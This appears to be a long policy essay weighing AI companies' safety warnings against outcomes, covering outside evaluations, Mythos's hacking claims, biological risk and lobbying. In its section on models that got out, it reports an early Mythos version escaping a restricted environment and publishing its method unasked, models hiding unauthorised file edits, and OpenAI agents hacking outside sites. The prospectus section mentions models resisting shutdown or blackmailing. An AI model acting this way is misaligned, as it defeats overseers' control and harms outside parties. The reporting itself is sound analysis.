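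The terms let evaluators tell readers more about the gaps in their evaluations than the 2025 contract extracts did. Transluce will say publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an uncensored report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

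Strait was right about the lack of standards, as the differences in the table show. Stosz was right that companies would choose their examiners, though they haven't always chosen friendly ones. In September, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, and OpenAI still chose Transluce as an examiner two months later. Stosz works for Transluce, so his employer has accepted a version of the arrangement he questioned.

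Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier METR investigation of OpenAI, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the attack and removed non-public data, but that the researchers said their main findings hadn't changed.

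Under these arrangements, companies can narrow the questions and delete some of the evidence, and Anthropic can still refuse to let SecureBio publish. This limits what the public can learn, but the published reports are still much better evidence than a system card that a company writes alone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need people inside the company who can tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

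Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said or done wrong or put the reason in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that they could be next.

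According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company didn't say publicly what else they had done.

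Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule while doing honest safety work or OpenAI used a minor breach as an excuse to remove critics. Either way, the remaining employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute partly about talking to evaluators, and they don't know exactly what is allowed. Many will probably say less, even if OpenAI never intended that.

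Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed the November agreement with METR, but gave it a narrower task than METR wanted. Balesni recalled that in his last week, he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

### What Anthropic told investors

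An executive who exaggerates in an essay risks little more than embarrassment, but investors can sue if a company's share prospectus contains a false statement about something important or leaves out something they needed to know. American law requires a company to disclose the risks to its business in a prospectus before it sells shares to the public.

This makes companies careful, but it penalises understating a danger more than overstating it. If a disaster happens and the prospectus never mentioned it, investors have a strong case. If the prospectus warns of a disaster that never comes, they have little to complain about. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in these filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A danger's appearance on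 the list is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks it likely. A specific statement of fact, such as Anthropic's disclosure that it was delaying a training run, is stronger evidence because a lie would be expensive.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, which was more than 250 pages long. According to the prospectus:

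- Advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop or use it without enough safeguards.
- Models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to keep themselves running.
- Models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to find, and progress could outrun Anthropic's ability to test new models and make them safe.
- An accident with another company's AI could hurt Anthropic's business by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

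NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic admits it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee they will be right.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found the filing much less alarming than Amodei's essays, writing that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If Anthropic stressed catastrophe mainly to impress investors, this document would have been an obvious place to do it. The founders' letter in the filing does still present the company as a response to AI's dangers.

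The filing's restraint might mean that the essays exaggerate what Anthropic believes. But Anthropic might also not have wanted to scare off buyers, or its lawyers might have preferred bland wording that nobody could quote in court after an accident.

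## Have the companies' warnings proved accurate?

AI companies have warned of extinction, which nobody can check in advance, but they have also given narrower warnings about fake news, hacking, biological weapons, runaway software and jobs. Enough time has passed to compare some of these narrower warnings with what happened.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

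OpenAI called the decision an experiment and released larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, so withholding it protected very little during the last ten weeks or so. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It also reported that readers found the model's writing fairly convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

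The harm OpenAI feared didn't appear in those nine months, although the company had said only that it might. People later used stronger models for all of these purposes, so OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but too early in warning about GPT-2. Critics still cite GPT-2 as the original false alarm. A reader brought it up in the comments on Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, which is about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

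### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't release the model to the public. It claimed that AI could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe." Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first.

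Finding a flaw in a program's code, such as a missing check on how much data it accepts, is a separate skill from exploiting it. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, for example to take over the computer. Anthropic's technical report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed a large improvement in both skills. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

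Many experts were unimpressed. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* reports that Yann LeCun called the announcement "BS from self-delusion" and said smaller models could do the same things. It also cites Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected that Anthropic had used vague language and left out the measurements outsiders would need to verify its claims. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked.

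Marcus objected more specifically, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, that the test was easier than a real attack, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He wrote that to a certain degree he felt "that we were played." He had also praised Anthropic for holding the model back.

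### The Firefox test

The 181 exploits came from 250 attempts, a success rate of 72.4%. Critics replied that the rate fell to about 4% without two particular flaws.

They had the number right. According to the system card, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in an old version of Firefox, with five attempts at each. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic then ran the test again without those two flaws. The card shows the results only as charts, but *Section 3*, an online transcription, gives a complete success rate of 4.4% for the second test.

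The same chart shows that without the two flaws, Mythos still gained at least partial control of the program in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. So the 72.4% figure mostly measures how reliably Mythos noticed and used the two most useful flaws, not its chance of exploiting a typical one. That skill is still worrying, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

Marcus's complaint about the test conditions was also correct. Anthropic ran the test without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The next version of Firefox also already had fixes for the flaws. Carlini and colleagues described another exploit that combined four flaws and did escape a browser's sandbox. But over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld most of the details and readers could not check its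 claims.

### How many findings people had checked

When Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, its contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and Anthropic extrapolated from those reports to the rest. This was weak evidence for the claim, and the 198 reports weren't a random sample, because the company sent its most serious findings to reviewers first.

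Better evidence came in May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. If the rest were similar, Mythos had found almost 3,900 serious flaws. This supports the claim of "thousands", although more than a third of the ratings checked were wrong.

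The software's maintainers were stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. By the maintainers' standard, roughly 3,000 of the 6,202 would be real flaws of high or critical severity.

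Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its checked findings were real, because the company had withdrawn 245 findings while maintainers had fixed only 202. But the withdrawals were 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, which matches Anthropic's figure. Most of the others were still waiting for a fix, and maintainers may yet reject many of them. More troubling is Garrity's observation that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings in all but had reported fewer than a tenth of them to anyone who could fix them.

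### Were the small models shown where to look?

The sceptics' most quoted result comes from AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheap or open-weight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured in its announcement. All eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

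Fort did show the small models where to look. He gave each one the single function that contained the flaw, told it that the function's data came from the network, and asked for a security assessment, whereas Mythos had started with the whole program. He wrote that his tests don't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves, and that Anthropic's results are real. But he argues that ordinary software can narrow the search and a cheap model can do the rest.

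At a reader's suggestion, Fort also showed six of the models the repaired code, three times each. Only one model correctly classified it as safe every time, and three never did. A model that reports a flaw both before and after the repair doesn't help its user tell flawed code from safe code.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test by another security company. The company gave five models, including the best public ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a whole file containing a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system OpenBSD. None gave a fully correct answer in eight attempts each. This wasn't a fair comparison either, since Anthropic had run Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, at a cost of just under $20,000.

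The gap was clearer in exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let in only about 304 at a time. Mythos split the instructions across 15 separate requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none produced that solution. Several produced alternatives that he found plausible but didn't test.

LeCun's claim therefore goes further than the evidence. Small models could analyse the flaw once somebody had pointed them to it, but nobody had shown that they could do the whole task without that help.

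### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results independent of Anthropic's own testing. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 completed 16.

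Planet Earth and Beyond presented these results as support for the sceptics, but the institute called Mythos a step up in a field that was already advancing quickly. The institute also said it couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms.

In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had finished. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, finished the first attack in three of ten attempts.

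That seems to support Marcus's view that Mythos was nothing special. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that some of the early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests and estimated that this stronger version was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

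Those tests mostly measured the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos had improved at *finding* them. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of the model, so a large part of the increase could have come from more searching rather than from Mythos being better at it.

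Software maintainers had very different experiences with Mythos. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used file-transfer tool curl, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that only one of the five problems Mythos reported was a vulnerability. Garrity counts three of the other four as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug, while Epoch AI counts all four as false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But several AI tools had already checked curl, so there may have been little left to find.

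Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Mozilla's official notice credited Claude with only three numbered entries. Mozilla often groups many bugs under one number, so the difference is less suspicious than it sounds.

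In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding flaws either. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws, however, has held up well.

### Was the fallout severe?

Anthropic had warned about damage as well as ability. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI tools, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. This is only partly reassuring, because criminals who find a flaw with AI don't register it and credit the tool. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyberattacks, also concluded that in the same period criminals mostly used AI to improve familiar methods.

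The autumn brought more disruption. AI had helped to double the number of flaws found in a year, according to VulnCheck research cited in Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. In October researchers disclosed weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and government websites in several countries went down. Some operators had taken their own sites offline because they feared an attack before they could install a fix.

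The experts Reuters interviewed agreed that defenders now had less time but disagreed about whether a wave of attacks would follow. Stenberg thought AI mostly found exotic flaws that criminals would struggle to use. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, expected a couple of years in which every week would feel "like the sky is falling," followed by safer software.

In November, outages hit American flights, Microsoft's email service and JPMorgan Chase. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only one recent outage to AI. That outage affected an internal communications system at the National Security Agency while the agency was installing a fix for a flaw that researchers had found with heavy use of AI.

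So far, the clearest damage has come from hurried repairs, and the severe fallout Anthropic thought possible hasn't happened. The company could argue that Project Glasswing prevented it, which may be partly true, but outsiders can't tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed. Anthropic's prediction that rivals would soon catch up has proved more accurate, since by the company's own account China's GLM-5.3 had nearly done so by October.

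### The release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a version. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the release came just over a week after the company filed for its share offering.

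However, the public didn't get the model that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic says separate AI systems screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The version without the hacking restrictions, Claude Mythos 5, went only to approved organisations. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models this capable once it had strong enough safeguards, so the release didn't contradict the warning.

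The speed is harder to explain. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Eighteen days later it said its own safeguards were ready. It had offered outsiders rewards for breaking them, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing nobody found a general method, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic may have finished the work in those 18 days, or it may have lowered its standard because it was about to sell shares. The published results aren't enough to establish which happened.

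### Biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice such help.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested models from that period in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks were harmless, but together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

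The trial is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn an ordinary person into a capable virologist in 2025, but it doesn't exclude a smaller effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

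The companies' warnings were also so cautious that almost no result could contradict them. A company risks little by saying "We can't rule it out", and a single trial can't refute that claim.

Newer models are much better at biology. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy and possibly in designing dangerous viruses. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised biology models without any training for the task. By September Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. Both assessments are the company's own. Predicting an experiment's result is also different from carrying out the experiment, which most of the novices failed to do.

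### Models that got out

AI researchers had warned for years that a system might break out of the computer environment where its developer was running it. In 2026 this happened several times.

Anthropic's Mythos system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way to reach the wider internet and sent the message, which the researcher received. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The model hadn't gained access to its own weights, so it couldn't have copied itself and run elsewhere.

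Anthropic also reported that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. One edited files without permission and then kept the changes out of the record. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. The company said it hadn't seen such severe behaviour in the final version.

OpenAI's agents did more harm because they attacked real outside systems. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but Transluce revealed the hacking of government websites.

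These events confirmed the warning that developers can't always contain their models. They also weaken the claim that the warnings are marketing, because software that ignores its instructions and attacks strangers shouldn't attract buyers. Outsiders have found serious incidents that the companies hadn't announced, which wouldn't happen if the companies were inventing the danger for publicity.

### Entry-level jobs

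In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to 10–20%. This warning looks more like a sales pitch than any of the others here, because a business may well want software that can replace half its junior staff.

In December 2025, seven months later, US unemployment was 4.4%. Yale's Budget Lab had found no clear disruption of the overall labour market that autumn. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. AI may not have caused all of that decline, since technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic.

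A 13% relative fall in one age group is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. But the change is in the direction Amodei predicted, and the five-year period he gave doesn't end until May 2030.

### Why this can't settle the risk of extinction

Suppose one expert thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and another thinks there is no chance at all. If a year passes without a catastrophe, an observer who found them equally believable should raise their confidence in the second expert only from 50% to about 50.3%, because the first expert had given that year a 99% chance of passing safely. The increase should be even smaller if the first expert thinks most of the danger lies in later years, when models are more capable.

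The warnings that came true don't settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe either. Anthropic's success in judging how well Mythos could exploit software shows that it can measure a model it has already built, but nobody has a record of accurately predicting how a far more capable system would behave. To cause a catastrophe, a system would probably need more than the ability to escape a test. It would also need lasting goals that conflicted with human survival, the ability to resist correction, and some means of killing or disempowering people. The 2026 incidents provide evidence about containment but very little about these other conditions.

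| Warning | Main test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People would misuse GPT-2 (2019) | Staged release over nine months | No strong evidence of misuse at full release |
| Mythos is a leap in exploiting flaws (2026) | Outside hacking tests | Supported |
| Mythos is a leap in finding flaws (2026) | Maintainers' experience, reported flaws | Many real flaws, but the size of the improvement is unclear |
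| The fallout from such models could be severe (2026) | Attacks and outages | Disruption from hurried repairs, no proven wave of attacks |
| AI could help novices make biological weapons (2025) | Trial with 153 novices | No significant effect with 2025 models |
| AI systems could escape their developers' control | Incidents in 2026 | Escapes and attacks on outsiders, but no lasting loss of control |
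| Half of entry-level office jobs could go (2025) | Employment data to the end of 2025 | Far from it, with some decline among young workers |

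## What do AI companies ask of lawmakers?

Since 2022 the large AI companies have supported or opposed laws in Brussels, California, New York and Washington. Most of these laws apply only to companies above a certain revenue, or to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (the additions and multiplications a computer performs).

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Result |
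|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test for serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Law since 2024, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
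| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with full duties only for companies above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same companies as SB 53 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report | Signed in December 2025, in effect from January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act, a House draft | The most powerful models, from companies above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, licensed audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Draft of June 2026 |

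None of the duties in the table would apply to a startup that trains only small models. This counts against the simplest version of the capture claim, that the rules overwhelm small rivals with paperwork.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose models were not in themselves "high-risk", a label that would have brought strict duties under the draft AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023, a month after Altman told the Senate that government intervention would be critical. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar outcome. The final law put general-purpose models in a separate category, with extra duties for the largest.

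OpenAI's argument had some merit. The same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and the Act's original design regulated uses rather than models. But OpenAI asked for oversight in Washington while working to narrow a binding law in Brussels, as we would expect if the deferral claim were true. A company seeking a barrier against competitors would have had reason to welcome the costly label, because European startups would have found it harder to afford.

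In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that spells out how to comply with the Act. Meta refused.

### California and New York

SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt at binding safety rules for frontier models. OpenAI told the bill's author in August 2024 that such rules were a matter for the federal government, only 15 months after Altman had proposed licensing powerful models. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta could have met its requirements more easily than almost anyone, so their opposition is strong evidence that they didn't see it as a useful barrier to competitors.

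Anthropic asked for large changes to the bill. It wanted to remove most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred, and to drop a new state office that would have overseen developers. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

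The following year Scott Wiener, who also wrote the earlier bill, proposed SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead.

In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups and noted that its main competitors already had similar safety policies. The law would therefore require little new from Anthropic. It also argued that without such a law, competition could tempt laboratories to weaken their safety programmes. Five months later, Anthropic itself dropped its commitment to pause development if its models became too dangerous. SB 53 didn't prevent this, because it requires companies to publish and follow a safety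 plan but lets them decide most of what the plan contains.

New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised an early version because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten to resemble SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it but repeated that they wanted a federal law.

Anthropic and OpenAI split again over a Massachusetts bill in 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported it and OpenAI objected to its AI provisions. OpenAI preferred something closer to Illinois's SB 315. That isn't a weak law, since its main difference from the California and New York laws is independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

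### Overriding the states

A federal law that preempts state laws could help AI companies either by replacing conflicting rules with one standard or by removing state rules without replacing them.

The first big attempt to block state AI laws came in 2025, when House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI regulation for ten years. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ban.

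In the New York Times, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws. He asked Congress to require AI companies to be open about their safety practices instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Two senators then proposed a five-year version of the ban that exempted some state laws, but only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that opposed the proposal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

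Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The White House followed with a four-page plan in March. Chilson defended the plan in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), pointing out that it would let states keep their general laws and called for protections for children and fraud victims.

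Companies do face some conflicting rules. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* (lockestep1776, 2026), a conservative case for a national standard, notes that a developer covered by both California and New York law must in practice meet New York's 72-hour deadline and can ignore California's 15-day one. That is inconvenient, but hardly crippling for a company with $500 million in revenue. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey that counted 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

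The Great American AI Act, drafted by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed audits and fines for large developers in exchange for a three-year ban on states regulating how companies build AI models. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet but thought that, as written, its preemption of state laws made it worse than nothing. More than 200 state legislators, nearly half of them Republicans, signed a letter against the preemption. In July Trahan and Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act.

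The table shows how the companies and Andreessen Horowitz have responded to the main proposals. A dash means no prominent public position.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to narrow it, later signed the code | Signed the code | Lobbied to narrow it, later signed the code | Refused to sign the code | — |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave qualified approval | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
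| SB 53 | Wanted other ways to comply | Endorsed | — | Called it a positive step once it was law | Critical |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed the final version | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | — | — | Opposed |
| Ten-year ban on state laws | Asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | Supported |
| Massachusetts bill | Objected | Supported | — | — | — |
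| Industry testing body | Joined the talks | Joined the talks | Its AI chief proposed it | Its chief executive reportedly opposed it | — |

### The calls to slow down and the "DMV for AI"

In June 2026 Amodei went beyond disclosure and asked for mandatory tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic's accompanying framework would let governments block dangerous models and impose fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, those companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Musk's xAI and perhaps Meta.

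A rule that applies to both Anthropic and its closest rivals gives Anthropic little advantage over them. But the research threshold could cover a well-funded newcomer before it has sold anything, unlike SB 53's full duties, which depend on revenue.

In July Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed testing body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. According to Adnkronos' *AI*, the rules would apply to any sufficiently powerful model, American or foreign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then discussed setting up a standards body themselves. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites people familiar with the talks, who said they would continue with or without the Trump administration. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

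David Sacks said that calling this self-regulation was a "fig leaf" for a new government regulator. He called it a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker, quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for testing, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture."

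The delay is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't obviously help the leaders. If every frontier model had to wait 60 days for approval, the company with the best unreleased model would lose the most, because its rivals could catch up in the meantime. The leaders would gain if the tests also covered challengers whom the wait would hurt more, or if the leaders wrote the tests to suit their own methods. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised the second objection when he accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and said the dispute was over "who writes" the rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez competes with those laboratories, so he has his own interest in who writes the rules.

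Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), an attack on the AI warnings, notes that large American meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 but fought successfully to make taxpayers fund it. Hassabis's plan would make the AI industry pay instead. That would benefit the large companies less, though inspectors funded by the industry may hesitate to offend it.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied, "go ahead." In his post, printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly and could slow down without any law, and that demanding a preferred set of rules in return "will look like blackmail." He also said the companies had business reasons for caution, because customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits.

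Sacks was right that each company could slow down alone, and Anthropic did so briefly in November. But one company's delay doesn't stop the others, and competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked for the government's help partly for that reason.

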